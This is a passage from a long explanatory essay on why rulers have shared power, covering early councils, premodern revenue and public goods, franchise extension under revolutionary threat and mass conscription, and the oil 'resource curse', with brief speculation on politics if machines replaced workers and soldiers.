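If output depended on owned capital and hardly on workers, this mechanism predicts that income would go to the owners, as it went to households with land and oxen. Capital is easier to leave to children than skill, so the transmission rate would rise and inequality would keep growing for generations. A landless villager could sell his work at harvest, but people without capital would have nothing similar to sell if production needed no workers. A plague or war that killed many people would no longer raise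 the survivors' wages.

If machines became as cheap and common as hoes, owning one would bring little income, and the gains would go to people who owned whatever remained scarce, such as the land, energy or materials that the machines needed. The evidence from ancient cities suggests that institutions could still limit how unequal ownership became, but it doesn't show whether they could do so where rulers didn't need their people's work.

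## Councils in early societies and the ruler's need for revenue

Rulers have usually needed their subjects' taxes and labour, and many have shared power to get them. In 1636 a French missionary among the Huron of North America compared their central council to the Estates General, a French assembly that had not met for over twenty years. Stasavage (2020) argues in *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* that this kind of consultation arose independently in many parts of the world, mostly where rulers were weak. He calls it early democracy, in which a ruler governs jointly with a council or assembly whose members are independent of him.

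*Origins of Early Democracy* (2020), by Ali Ahmed and David Stasavage, argues that a ruler consults people because he doesn't know how much they produce. He might instead bargain with them because he has no other source of income. Researchers have tested the two explanations on different sets of societies.

### Councils were common but elections were not

Stasavage finds that slightly more than half of the societies in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample had a council in the local community, and about a third had one in a central government. Ahmed and Stasavage, in *Origins of Early Democracy Appendix*, count councils at either level and find them in about 60% of the societies. Many of the descriptions date from the colonial period, but Europeans probably didn't introduce most of these councils, since peoples who had borrowed more foreign words were no more likely to have one.

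Elections were much rarer than councils. *The Indigenous Roots of Representative Democracy*, by Bentzen, Hariri and Robinson, uses data on how societies chose their leaders and counts election as democratic. Ahmed and Stasavage's appendix shows that only about 15% of societies in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample elected their local headman, and about 10% in the rest of the Ethnographic Atlas. Early democracy was therefore widespread only if it means consultation rather than voting for leaders. The code for councils is also broad, because a meeting of a few elders counts the same as an assembly of every household. According to one estimate Stasavage cites, two-thirds of local councils had broad participation.

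Early states varied just as much. In *Historical Government*, Heldring (2025) examined a group of them in the Seshat database and found that some had no bureaucrats and nobody clearly in charge.

### Why a ruler might ask

Suppose half of a ruler's villages harvest 100 sacks of grain and half harvest 70, and villagers will leave if he lets their village keep fewer than 50. If he knew each harvest, he could take 50 sacks from each rich village and 20 from each poor one, an average of 35. If he can't tell them apart, he has to demand the same from both. Demanding 50 drives away the poor villagers and brings in an average of 25, while demanding 20 brings in only 20.

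A rich village has no reason to tell the ruler that it is rich unless it gets something in return. Suppose he lets a council decide how to spend the tax, and the rich villages then agree to pay 35 sacks towards defences they want. Everyone gains from the council. The ruler now averages 27.5 sacks, the rich villages keep 65 instead of 50, and the poor ones stay and pay 20.

The council is worth less to the ruler if harvests vary less. If the villages grew 100 and 90 sacks, he could demand 40 from each and lose only 5 on average by not knowing which village grew more. The council is also worth less if he can find this out for himself. With the original harvests, surveyors who graded the land could get him the full 35 sacks, so he would prefer them to a council if they cost less than 7.5 sacks per village.

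Ahmed and Stasavage therefore expected more councils where farm output varied more from place to place. They used estimates of how many calories the best crops could yield without irrigation in squares of land about 10 kilometres across. They measured variation as the standard deviation across nine neighbouring squares.

In the main comparison of 158 societies, which controls for geography and differences between world regions, councils were more common where yields varied more (coefficient 0.064, standard error 0.022). Because variability is measured on a nearly logarithmic scale, a tenfold increase in it raised the chance of having a council by about 15 percentage points. Even with the controls, the model accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in which societies had councils, so most of that variation has other causes.

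The land's potential to produce food mattered less for councils. Stasavage finds them in 66% of societies on land of above-average potential and 55% of the others. Productive land did predict central government, which existed in about 40% of societies on the more productive land and a quarter of the others. Variability had no clear effect on centralisation. Whether people lived mainly on roots or cereals made no clear difference to whether a society had a council, although this distinction is central to the theory about grain and taxation.

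### How well the result holds up

The link between variable land and councils held up under several checks. It hardly changed after adjusting for the similarity of neighbouring societies, one form of Galton's problem. Variable land might also have led to councils by encouraging trade or food sharing, which a council could manage, but variability had no clear connection with trade. The link also remained after allowing for food sharing and food shortages, although the necessary data were available for only about half the societies.

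Other checks are less favourable. When Ahmed and Stasavage compared only societies with the same principal crop, the estimate fell to 0.052 and was no longer statistically significant, partly because the sample shrank to 128. The relationship was strong in Mesoamerica and the Andes but absent in Africa. Their model allows for exceptions because it predicts that variability matters only where people can credibly threaten to revolt or leave. But Africa's result is hard to explain this way, since Stasavage cites research arguing that the continent's low population density made leaving easy.

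More basically, the measure may not capture what rulers didn't know. Soil quality changes slowly, so a ruler who has taxed a valley for decades should know which villages are rich. Ahmed and Stasavage respond by using the exchange of crops after 1492. Societies where the exchange changed yields more unevenly from place to place were also more likely to have councils. But ethnographers described most of these societies centuries later, when rulers had already had a long time to learn about the new crops.

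*The Origins of Political Institutions* follows 44 major polities in ancient Mesopotamia every half-century from 3050 to 1750 BCE. The paper treats vineyards as very hard for outsiders to assess. The spread of vineyards was associated with stronger rights for farmers to use their land, but not with wider sharing of political decisions. Rulers who couldn't observe production may therefore have won farmers' cooperation by giving them more secure rights to land rather than a greater say in political decisions.

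How well people could do by leaving also matters in this theory. Stasavage uses population density as a proxy for this in a database of 172 Native American groups in western North America. About three-quarters of the groups with 0.2 to 1 person per square mile had councils, while none of those with more than 25 did. Density is a rough proxy, because crowded societies also tend to be larger and more centralised.

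### Soil maps, writing and officials

The alternative to a council was a bureaucracy whose staff the ruler chose and controlled. Officials could assess harvests and collect taxes themselves, and writing let them keep records and report from a distance. By the late fourteenth century, Chinese officials had "fish scale" maps, named after the shapes of the plots, which recorded the soil in each field for setting taxes. Aztec registers used different symbols for sandy, gravelly and clayey soils. In England, the Domesday Book of the 1080s listed the kingdom's taxable wealth but recorded little or nothing about soil quality. Stasavage concludes that Europe's technological backwardness helped early democracy survive there.

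He finds some support for this in the Standard Cross-Cultural Sample. Among societies without bureaucrats, land was much more variable in those that had councils than in those that didn't, but among societies with bureaucrats there was almost no difference. This fits the idea that officials could replace a council as a source of information. But bureaucrats existed almost only in societies with some authority above the local community, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of a society's size.

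Stasavage also thinks it mattered whether councils or bureaucracies came first. People already used to meeting in a council could control a bureaucracy that came later, whereas a ruler who already had officials had little reason to create a council. Research on modern countries gives this some support. Hariri's *The Autocratic Legacy of Early Statehood* links early state development to less democracy today. Bentzen, Hariri and Robinson find that countries whose earlier societies elected their leaders tend to be more democratic now, but only where those societies were strong enough to influence national politics. *Power and Persistence*, the appendix to their study, covers 825 societies and measures this strength indirectly, classing 376 of them as powerful because people lived in compact or complex settlements.

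Ahmed and Stasavage's theory doesn't require councils to last. They write in their appendix that councils should change as rulers' information changes, for example when new technology makes production easier to observe. Yet they find that past councils are associated with about one extra point on a seven-point scale of limits on the executive in modern countries. Habits of consultation may have outlived their original purpose, or some lasting feature of these places may have favoured limits on rulers in both periods.

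### Where the money came from

Even a ruler with excellent information may have to bargain if most of his income comes from his subjects. Blanton and Fargher (2009), in *Collective Action in the Evolution of Pre-Modern States*, tested this idea on 30 states, from classical Athens to nineteenth-century African kingdoms. They distinguish internal revenue, which came from broad taxes on the population's production, trade or labour, from external revenue, which came from sources that rulers controlled directly, such as royal estates, trade monopolies, slaves and conquests.

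They then scored each state on public goods, including roads, water supply, public safety and food distribution. They scored control over the ruler separately, on a scale from 6 to 18, based on whether people could judge or remove him, whether he had to follow a moral code and how much better he lived than everyone else. The table gives the averages and some individual cases.

| State | Main revenue | Public goods | Control over ruler |
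|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 16 states | Internal or mixed | 20.1 | 11.4 |
| Average of 14 states | External | 13.2 | 8.7 |
| Athens, 403–322 BCE | Mixed | 20 | 18 |
| Venice, 1290–1600 | Internal | 21 | 16.5 |
| Ming China, mainly 15th century | Internal | 22 | 14.5 |
| Lamu, East Africa, 1800–1870 | External | 10 | 14.5 |
| England, 1327–1336 | External | 11 | 8.5 |
| Tibet, 1792–1951 | Internal | 19.5 | 6 |

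The correlation between internal or mixed revenue and public goods is 0.79, so the source of revenue accounts for about 62% of the variation. Its correlation with control over the ruler is 0.44, which accounts for about 19% of the variation. Rulers who taxed broadly nearly always provided more public goods but were not always easier to restrain. Tibet, for example, relied on internal revenue but had the joint lowest score for control over its ruler.

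Stasavage treats China as the main example of rule by officials without consent. Ming China and England seem to contradict him, but the two accounts measure different things. Ming officials could criticise the emperor, and a separate branch of government collected complaints about administrators, but neither practice gave taxpayers a vote on their taxes. A government can therefore answer to its subjects in some ways without consulting them.

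Blanton and Fargher spent almost a year looking for states with enough information on revenue and government. A third of those they chose are in sub-Saharan Africa and none are in Central Asia. States that taxed widely may also have left better records, which would make their public works easier to find. The two researchers coded the cases themselves, scoring about 80% of them independently before comparing results. This guards against carelessness, but both knew what the theory predicted, so their scores could still reflect shared expectations.

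Causation could also run the other way, and the data can't rule this out because each state appears only once. People pay taxes more willingly to a government that builds roads and punishes corrupt officials, so good government may have made broad taxation possible. Blanton and Fargher also tried to code how easily people could leave, but the results were mixed and hard to interpret.

### Power sharing in archaeological evidence

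*The distribution of power and inclusiveness across deep time* (Feinman, Stasavage and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to societies that left few or no texts. It covers 40 cases from 31 polities and uses 27 indicators of whether power was concentrated and whether ordinary people could take part. A walled palace or monuments to individual rulers raised a society's autocracy score, and large open spaces where people could assemble lowered it.

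External revenue was again a strong predictor, accounting for 54% of the variation in autocracy. Population accounted for only 11% and the number of levels of hierarchy for 17%, so a state's size is a poor guide to how autocratic it was. No continent was consistently more autocratic than the others.

However, the figure for revenue is probably too high. One of the four signs of external revenue is royal estates, which a society without a king or prince could hardly have, so the measure of revenue already includes part of what it should explain. Specialists coded the cases they knew best, after helping to design the indicators with the theory about revenue in mind. Rome also appears seven times, at different dates, so the 40 cases are not independent.

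The study complicates the claim that bureaucracies replaced consultation. States that chose officials for their ability and bound them by rules tended to share power more, while autocrats relied on relatives and allies. For example, when the Roman Republic became the Empire, men loyal to the emperor replaced elected officials. The important factor may be whether officials answer only to the ruler, which fits Stasavage's view that a council and a bureaucracy can work together.

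### Losing the need for information or for revenue

Under Ahmed and Stasavage's mechanism, a ruler who could see what everyone produced without asking would have less reason to consult them. He would still need their taxes, so people who could leave or refuse to pay would keep some bargaining power. He might continue to provide public goods and punish corrupt officials without giving taxpayers a say, much as Ming emperors did. Assemblies that already controlled the officials might survive, but new ones would be less likely to form.

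Subjects would lose more if a ruler no longer needed their revenue. He would have little reason to ask what they could pay, even if his information was poor, and Blanton and Fargher's results suggest that public goods would decline most. His need for their revenue could end if income from a few assets he controlled replaced taxes on people's work, as in some modern oil states. Subjects could then bargain only over something else he needed from them, such as military service.

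## Industrial workers, mass armies and the vote

Early democracy seldom involved mass voting, and in 1914 only about a fifth of independent states had competitive elections in which all men could vote. After the First World War the share was 42%, according to *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (Boix, 2023). Two leading explanations hold that elites shared power because they needed ordinary people, either as workers, who could strike or revolt, or as soldiers. The explanation about soldiers depends on military technology, while the one about workers depends partly on the value of labour and partly on whether a crowd can defeat an army.

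### Why an elite would share power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that European elites gave poor citizens the vote to prevent revolution, even though the poor outnumbered the rich and could vote to tax them. An elite could instead promise to tax itself while keeping power, but citizens would refuse if they expected it to break the promise once the danger had passed. The vote let citizens set future taxes themselves, and it was much harder to take back than a promise.

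The two set out a simple model in their book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy*. A revolution would destroy part of the country's income and let the citizens share the rest. To prevent one, the elite can promise redistribution, create a democracy or use force. With the terms rearranged, it chooses democracy if

p × G < θ − μ ≤ G  and  κ × θ ≥ L

Here θ is the elite's share of total income and μ is the share of total income that a revolution would destroy, so citizens would gain θ − μ by revolting. In a democracy, citizens would vote for taxes that gain them G and lose the elite L, both as shares of total income. If the elite promises to tax itself at the same rate, it keeps that promise with probability p. Repression would cost the elite a share κ of its own income.

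Citizens must gain more from revolution than from the elite's best promise, but no more than from democracy. Repression must also leave the elite no better off than democracy would.

Suppose total income is 100 coins and the elite, the richest tenth, receives 50. A revolution would destroy 42 coins and leave the citizens with 58, a gain of 8. In a democracy they would vote for a 30% tax and divide the revenue equally among everyone. Ignoring any output lost to taxation, the elite would pay 15 coins and get 3 back, so the citizens would gain 12. If the elite promises the same tax but has only an even chance of keeping its word, the promise is worth 6 coins on average, and the citizens would rather revolt. The vote is worth 12, more than they would gain from a revolution, so it satisfies them. The elite therefore grants it, unless repression would cost the elite less than 12 coins.

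Inequality makes revolution more attractive to citizens, but it also makes repression more attractive to the elite, who would lose more to taxes. In the model, citizens have little reason to revolt when a society is very equal, and the elite may prefer to use force when it is very unequal.

The model makes revolution easier than it usually is. A revolution always succeeds, and everyone has a reason to join because only those who take part share the spoils. Citizens don't need to be useful as workers, as long as they can seize the elite's wealth. The value of their labour still matters because strikes are one of the threats they can make, and because the elite lose more from repression if production stops without willing workers.

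### Did fear of revolution extend the vote?

Britain widened the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884. Acemoglu and Robinson point to years of riots before the 1832 act and quote the prime minister, Earl Grey, who said the principle of his reform was "to prevent the necessity for revolution". They also cite the economic downturn and the Hyde Park riots that preceded the 1867 act, which increased the electorate from 1.4 million to 2.5 million.

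Osborne (2017) objects in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"* that by "revolution" Grey meant a sweeping change to the electoral system, including universal suffrage, not a rebellion. He also found that Acemoglu and Robinson had joined remarks that Grey made on different occasions. If Osborne is right, Grey was still making a small concession to avoid a larger one, but the quotation isn't evidence that he feared an uprising.

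Votes in Parliament offer better evidence than speeches. Aidt and Franck (2019), in *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, studied how members of the House of Commons voted on 22 March 1831, when the first version of the reform bill passed by a single vote. Peaceful agitation and mass support for reform played an important part. Some members also had a selfish reason to vote for the bill, because their counties would gain seats. Violent unrest in towns had some influence, but unrest in the countryside did not. These results only partly support the theory in its best-known case, although peaceful crowds can also make an elite worry about what might follow.

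A wider test supports the theory more strongly. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen examined suffrage reforms in Europe from 1820 to 1938 and used revolutions in neighbouring countries as a proxy for the threat of revolution at home. Reverse causation is unlikely, because one country's reforms would rarely cause a revolution next door. But a foreign revolution can spread democratic ideas as well as fear, and the proxy can't separate the two effects.

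Germany had Europe's largest socialist party in the late nineteenth century, yet its workers got a welfare state long before they got real democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation is that when workers are organised well enough to threaten revolution nearly every year, the elite can't abandon its promises, so the workers may accept redistribution without democracy. *Why did the West Extend the Franchise? A Correction* (2018) corrects the proposition from which they derived this result. The simpler model above doesn't depend on that proposition.

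Acemoglu and Robinson accept that the American evidence is more mixed. By the late 1840s every state had given the vote to white men, with relatively little conflict. They also think changing social values may explain women's suffrage better than fear of revolution does.

### Equality, mobile capital and skills

The political scientist Carles Boix puts more weight on how much elites had to lose, in a 2003 book summarised in *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026). Where incomes are fairly equal, poor voters gain less from heavy taxes on the rich, so the rich have less reason to resist democracy. Mobile capital has a similar effect, because a government that taxes factory owners or investors too heavily may drive their money abroad. Landowners and oil companies can't move their land or wells. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, some inequality is necessary to make revolution attractive, but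 in Boix's theory more equality always helps democracy.

Boix's 2023 paper traces equality to the skills employers needed. Early factories replaced artisans with unskilled workers, and the skilled share of the workforce in American manufacturing fell from 39% in 1850 to 23% in 1910. In Britain, the labour share of national income fell from about 60% in 1800 to 45% by 1845. Electricity and the assembly line then increased demand for people who could read instructions and repair machines. The average annual wage in the American car industry rose from $594 in 1904 to more than $1,600 in 1924. As pay rose and incomes became more equal, elites had less to fear from voters. Since about 1980, information technology has favoured highly educated workers and made incomes less equal again.

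The dates fit this account only loosely. Britain's reforms of 1867 and 1884 came before the assembly line, and so did male suffrage in the countries that had it by 1914. The number of democracies then fell from 28 after the First World War to 13 by 1940. Boix himself notes that industry in most of Europe was much the same in the late 1940s as in the 1920s, yet democracy lasted the second time. He credits a political bargain in which workers moderated their demands in return for growth. Demand for skills may have made that bargain easier, but it doesn't explain why people struck it in one decade and not another.

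### Does income lead to democracy?

Rich countries are more often democratic than poor ones. To test whether growth is the cause, researchers use country fixed effects, which compare each country with its own past. In *Income and Democracy* (2008), Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson and Yared found that the link vanished when they did this. Countries that grew faster than others did not move further toward democracy. Acemoglu and his colleagues suggested that events centuries ago had put some countries on a path to both wealth and democracy.

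One reply, by Cervellati, Jung, Sunde and Vischer (2014), found that higher income led to more democracy in countries that had never been colonies and to less in former colonies, so averaging across all countries obscured both effects. Boix instead uses a longer period, because the 2008 study relied mainly on data from 1960 onwards, when many rich countries had already become democratic. In his data for 1900 to 2017, both income and equality are associated with democracy, even with fixed effects for countries and years. The association with equality is weaker in richer countries.

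Boix's measure of inequality is a weak point. It combines figures on household incomes and landholding with the share of workers in agriculture, and a statistical model fills in missing early years. A country that industrialises may therefore look more equal partly because fewer people farm. Causation may also run from democracy to income. Von Knebel cites a 2019 study by Acemoglu and others in which income per person rose by about 20% after countries became democratic.

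Income is also a poor proxy for the value of labour. Most of the rich dictatorships in Boix's data are oil exporters, whose income does not come mainly from their citizens' work. These exceptions suggest that how a country earns its income may matter as much as the amount.

### How railways made mass armies possible

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski used the term "military participation ratio" for the share of a population that serves in the armed forces. In *Military Organization and Society* (1954), he argued that a high ratio tends to reduce social inequality, because rulers who depend on many soldiers have to grant them more. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage examined what determined this ratio in 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000, using data on 443 country-years of war.

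| Century | Average size of a great power's forces in wartime | Share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

Before railways, armies had to find most of their food on the march. An army of millions would have stripped the land around it and starved. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they lived off the land. Trains could carry food and ammunition as well as men, and the telegraph let generals command much larger forces.

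The French made the first major military use of railways in 1859. Onorato and colleagues found that great powers at war after that year had about 2 million more men in their forces than before, with a standard error of 0.5 million, and mobilised an extra 2.1% of their populations. They found no similar jump after 1789, although many scholars credit the French Revolution with creating the mass army. When they accounted for the length of each country's railways, the jump after 1859 shrank to 0.2 million and was no longer statistically significant. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more men.

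The paper cites evidence that governments expecting war tended to take control of existing railways without laying more track, which makes it less likely that states built more railways because they wanted large armies. The two world wars are a bigger concern because they account for much of the rise in army size, and the results change when both are removed from the data.

After 1970, forces were about 1.2 million smaller and mobilisation fell by 2 percentage points. The team attributes this to missiles and other guided weapons, which let states deliver explosives from a distance with fewer soldiers. This is plausible, but great powers fought few wars after 1970, and nuclear weapons and changing attitudes to war could also explain the decline.

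### Votes for conscripts

Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni argue that elites offered political rights to persuade citizens to fight. As von Knebel describes their theory, the vote made a promise of redistribution credible to men who were risking their lives. The theory uses Acemoglu and Robinson's idea that the vote makes such promises credible, but replaces the threat of revolution with the need for soldiers as the reason elites extended it.

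In *The Martial Origins of Democracy* (2018), Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues tested whether conscription led to wider voting rights. They used data from 1817 onwards and excluded countries where all men could already vote. That left 1,371 country-years and 47 extensions of the vote to men of lower social classes. The table shows the estimated chance of an extension in any one year, after allowing for income, growth, urbanisation and other differences.

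| | Peace | War |
|---|---|---|
| No conscription | about 1.5% | about 1.5% |
| Conscription | 2.3% | 11.9% |

Only the figure for conscription during war differs clearly from the others. The pattern also held within countries over time. Because only 47 extensions are divided among four situations, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

Wars might also widen the vote because soldiers can threaten their own government. Acemoglu and Robinson point out that armed citizens hold unusual power until they go home, as in Germany in 1918. Ingesson and colleagues reasoned that this threat should be greatest just after a war and lead to full transitions to democracy. Among 6,317 country-years of authoritarian rule, they found no link between conscription and such transitions, even after wars. They conclude that governments widened the vote mostly to compensate soldiers for the risks they took.

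Votes given to soldiers as compensation didn't always carry much power. The German Empire, one of the team's examples, gave the vote to all men over 25 in 1871, just after the Franco-Prussian War, but the elite kept control of the government. Acemoglu and Robinson note that landlords controlled voting in the countryside and that parliament couldn't appoint ministers.

Elites may also have extended the vote because poorer citizens were more willing to fund weapons. *Democracy and International Conflict* (2016) presents a model in which poorer citizens bear less of the tax cost of arms and so choose to spend more on them. An elite can therefore make its country more formidable by letting them decide. The evidence comes from case studies of Britain, France and the United States. Such studies can show that the idea is possible but not how often it applies.

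### Taxing the rich in wartime

Governments could compensate soldiers with money as well as votes. According to Ingesson and colleagues, Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage have shown that governments greatly increased taxes on the rich in the twentieth century to make up for the sacrifices of those who fought in the world wars. It seemed fair to take more from the rich when poor men had to risk their lives.

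*Democracy, War, and Wealth* (2012), Scheve and Stasavage's study of inheritance taxes between 1816 and 2000, found little evidence that wider suffrage raised these taxes and very strong evidence that mass mobilisation did. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, which assumes that poor voters will tax the rich. They cite the rise in British taxes from 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, but that period includes the First World War. Their figures on income inequality support the model better, because the Gini coefficient for England and Wales fell from 0.63 in 1871 to 0.44 in 1901, before any mass mobilisation.

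Boix doubts that war made incomes more equal and attributes the change to new methods of production. Both views could be true if war explains tax rates and technology explains wages before tax.

### Conscripts without rights and voters without conscription

Russia made conscription universal in 1874 and communist China did so in 1953, but neither gave its people a real choice of government. Onorato and colleagues' data also show that Britain had no conscription until 1916, after it had widened the vote three times. Asal, Conrad and Toronto (2016) found that democracies are less likely than autocracies to introduce conscription, according to Ingesson and colleagues.

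These cases suggest that a ruler who needs soldiers, like a landowner who needs workers, can use force instead of offering them more. A mass army can strengthen demands for the vote, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for democracy.

Women's suffrage fits the theory about armies least well. By 1914, women could vote on the same terms as men in four countries, none of which had drafted women. Ingesson and colleagues found no tendency for conscription to bring women the vote, which is consistent with governments rewarding conscripts, who were men. But women's work in wartime sometimes helped them get the vote. Canada gave the vote to military nurses in 1917, and Britain gave it to many women over 30 in 1918, largely because of their part in the war effort.

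### Why democracy outlived the mass army

The conditions that produce democracy may differ from those that sustain it, a distinction central to von Knebel's argument. Conscription declined steeply after the Cold War, yet about 60% of countries were democracies in the early 2000s, a larger share than in the age of mass armies. Conscripts don't seem to have been protecting democracy anyway. Ingesson and colleagues found that democracies with conscription were just as likely to suffer coups as those without it. Argentina had conscription when soldiers overthrew its elected governments in 1930, 1955 and 1976, and conscripts helped carry out Chile's coup in 1973.

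Boix thinks prosperity now does more to protect democracy. A rich person in a rich country can lose an election, pay higher taxes and still live very well, so taking power by force isn't worth the trouble. Poorer voters have less reason to risk growth by demanding heavy redistribution. This would explain why few developed countries have stopped being democracies, even though von Knebel cites a count of 36 democratic breakdowns worldwide since the early 1990s.

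Institutions also make democracy hard, but not impossible, to reverse. The French government gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, took it away from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and fell to Louis Napoleon's coup the following year. In Acemoglu and Robinson's book, elites are more likely to overthrow a democracy if inequality is high or their wealth is easy to tax.

Democracy has survived since 1970 in countries that no longer needed mass armies, but elites in those countries still depended on other people's labour and taxes. Its survival therefore doesn't show whether democracy would last if workers were no longer needed either.

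### When workers and soldiers are no longer needed

If machines did most work, strikes would cost owners less and repression would interrupt less production. In the worked example, democracy costs the elite 12 coins. If repression cost 15, mostly because people would stop working, the elite would prefer democracy. If machines kept running and repression cost only 5, the elite would use force. Citizens could still win concessions if they could seize or destroy the machines, so the outcome would also depend on military technology.

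If wars needed few soldiers, governments would have less reason to reward people for fighting. Most democracies already let nearly all adults vote, so the effect there would be mainly on taxes and benefits. In dictatorships, war would be less likely to bring people the vote.

An existing democracy would start from a stronger position, because its voters could tax the owners of machines before losing their other sources of power. But heavy taxes would give those owners more to gain from a coup. Boix's argument implies that the owners might accept the taxes if they were rich enough. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument implies that the owners would compare the taxes with what they would lose by taking power, and they would lose less if they no longer needed other people to work or fight for them.

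## Oil states and government income that needs few workers

Oil has at times supplied more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Libya and several other countries, and the industry employs few people for the income it brings in. These countries are the closest modern equivalent of the premodern states that relied on external revenue.

Political scientists call oil states rentier states. Rent means income above what it costs to produce something, so if a barrel of oil costs $10 to extract and sells for $60, the rent is $50. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross 2001) uses Hazem Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, in which foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people help to produce it. Countries that export crops don't usually qualify, because farming needs many workers and most of the money goes to private sellers.

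### How oil money could protect a ruler

Oil lets a government keep taxes low, and people who pay little tax may be less inclined to demand a say in how the government spends it. Historians have argued that in early modern England and France, demands for representation grew when monarchs tried to raise taxes. The political scientist John Waterbury doubts that this applies to the Middle East, where he argues that heavy taxes have caused revolts but not demands for democracy.

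A government can also use oil money to buy support with jobs, subsidies and contracts. Ross cites studies suggesting that Mexico's oil boom in the 1970s helped keep one party in power. Other scholars think rulers use the money to stop merchants and civic groups from becoming independent of the state. Oil can pay for repression too. During a boom in the 1990s, the Republic of Congo's government built up its army and trained a special presidential guard.

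Another explanation is that workers in oil states have less bargaining power. Factories and offices need educated people with specialised skills, who can bargain because they are hard to replace. An oil boom can make a country rich without creating many such jobs. This would help explain why most of the rich dictatorships in Boix's data are oil exporters.

### Less democracy where exports are mostly oil

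Ross tested these ideas on 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, using a democracy score from 0 to 10. In simplified form, his result is

Democracy = 0.25 × Democracy five years earlier − 0.035 × Oil + 0.92 × ln(Income) + other factors

Here Oil is the value of fuel exports as a percentage of national income, and Income is income per person, both measured five years earlier. Fuel exports worth 45% of national income, roughly the level of Angola or Kuwait in 1995, lower the score by a little over 1.5 points. Exports of metals and other minerals had a similar effect. As the theory predicts, exports of food and other crops did not.

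New oil also makes a country richer, and higher income raises the score. Ross calculated the net effect of a field producing $10 billion of oil a year in a country of 20 million people. The country's score would fall by 0.93 points if its income per person had been $800, but only by 0.16 if it had been $8,000.

The effect also appeared outside the Middle East, but it was smaller there. When Ross controlled for any other traits shared by countries in the Arabian Peninsula and sub-Saharan Africa, his estimate of oil's effect fell by about 60% but remained statistically significant.

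His evidence on the mechanisms is weaker. Controlling for the share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%, compared with 7% for government spending and 6% for military spending. All three reductions are in the expected direction, but most of the effect remains unexplained. Oil exporters also spent more on their armed forces but did not clearly have more soldiers.

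### Why the choice of years and comparison matters

Ross mostly compared different countries, and oil states may differ from others in ways nobody measured. His measure of oil, fuel exports as a share of national income, can also mislead because it rises when other industries fail, perhaps under a bad government. When he compared each country with its own past, oil no longer had a significant effect, but his data covered only 27 years, a short time for political systems to change.

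In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made the same kind of comparison with data going back to 1800 and concluded that there was no resource curse. In their main analysis of 163 countries, more oil went with slightly more democracy. They also examined 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. Resource income seemed to go with less democracy in eight and more in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

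Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data in *The Big Oil Change* and reached a different conclusion. They note that no country produced as much as $100 of oil per person before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Even then, a few large international companies kept most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. In the 1960s and 1970s governments renegotiated their contracts or nationalised the industry. According to one study they cite, the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. If oil protects rulers by giving them money, it could have given them little protection before governments received most of the profit.

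The table shows the chance that a country would become a democracy in any one year.

| Period | Less than $100 of oil per person | More than $100 of oil per person |
|---|---|---|
| 1800–2002 | 1.23% | 1.58% |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |

Only the last row shows a statistically significant difference. At the rates in that row, a dictatorship with little oil had a 31% chance of becoming a democracy within ten years, and one with more oil had a 15% chance. Countries with more than $500 of oil per person became democratic at a rate of 0.74% a year.

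Andersen and Ross also object to judging oil states only against their own past. In an invented example, the average oil state rises from 30 to 40 on a 100-point democracy scale between 1975 and 2005, while other countries rise from 45 to 65. Someone who looks only at the oil states will conclude that oil did no harm, even though they fell 10 points further behind the other countries. Haber and Menaldo did run one test that compared oil states with their neighbours. When Andersen and Ross repeated it with different statistical models and allowed the effect of oil to change after 1980, more oil was associated with less democracy in all four versions, and the result was significant in three.

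Andersen and Ross's explanation of the timing is less secure. Nationalisations peaked between 1973 and 1976, but in the year-by-year analysis oil's overall effect is clearly negative only if the change is dated to 1982 or later. They reply that governments often took five or ten years to gain control of the income, an explanation Andersen and Ross lacked the data to test country by country. Political Violence at a Glance's *Was the End of the Cold War the Beginning of the Oil Curse?* (2018) raises a rival explanation, that the change came from how major powers influenced other countries' politics. Many dictatorships without oil became democracies around the end of the Cold War, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

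The size of the effect also depends on the year after which it is taken to begin. An extra $2,618 of oil per person, a large but not extreme difference, lowers the 100-point score by 1 point over five years if the effect begins after 1980, and by 4.7 points if it begins after 1984. Andersen and Ross think both figures are too low because they average dictatorships, where oil seems to matter, with democracies, where it seems not to.

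### Later estimates

Dictatorships tend to publish fewer statistics, so an analyst who drops incomplete cases loses many of the countries that matter most here. Lall imputed the missing values instead and, like Andersen and Ross, found a negative relationship between oil and democracy only after the nationalisations of the 1970s.

*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov, 2013) combined the results of many earlier studies and found a negative association between oil and democracy worldwide, with notable differences between regions. Pooling studies reduces the influence of chance but can't remove a bias that most of them share. However, *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?* (O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent) used several methods and found no robust long-run effect. *Oil and Democracy in Russia* (Treisman, 2010) concluded that in countries with an established oil industry, even large increases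 in mineral income make little difference to the political system.

In Latin America, oil may even have helped democracy. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites research by Thad Dunning in which the region's dictatorships were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. A possible reason, based on Acemoglu and Robinson's model, is that if oil pays for schools and pensions, poor voters have less need to tax the rich, so the rich lose less by accepting democracy.

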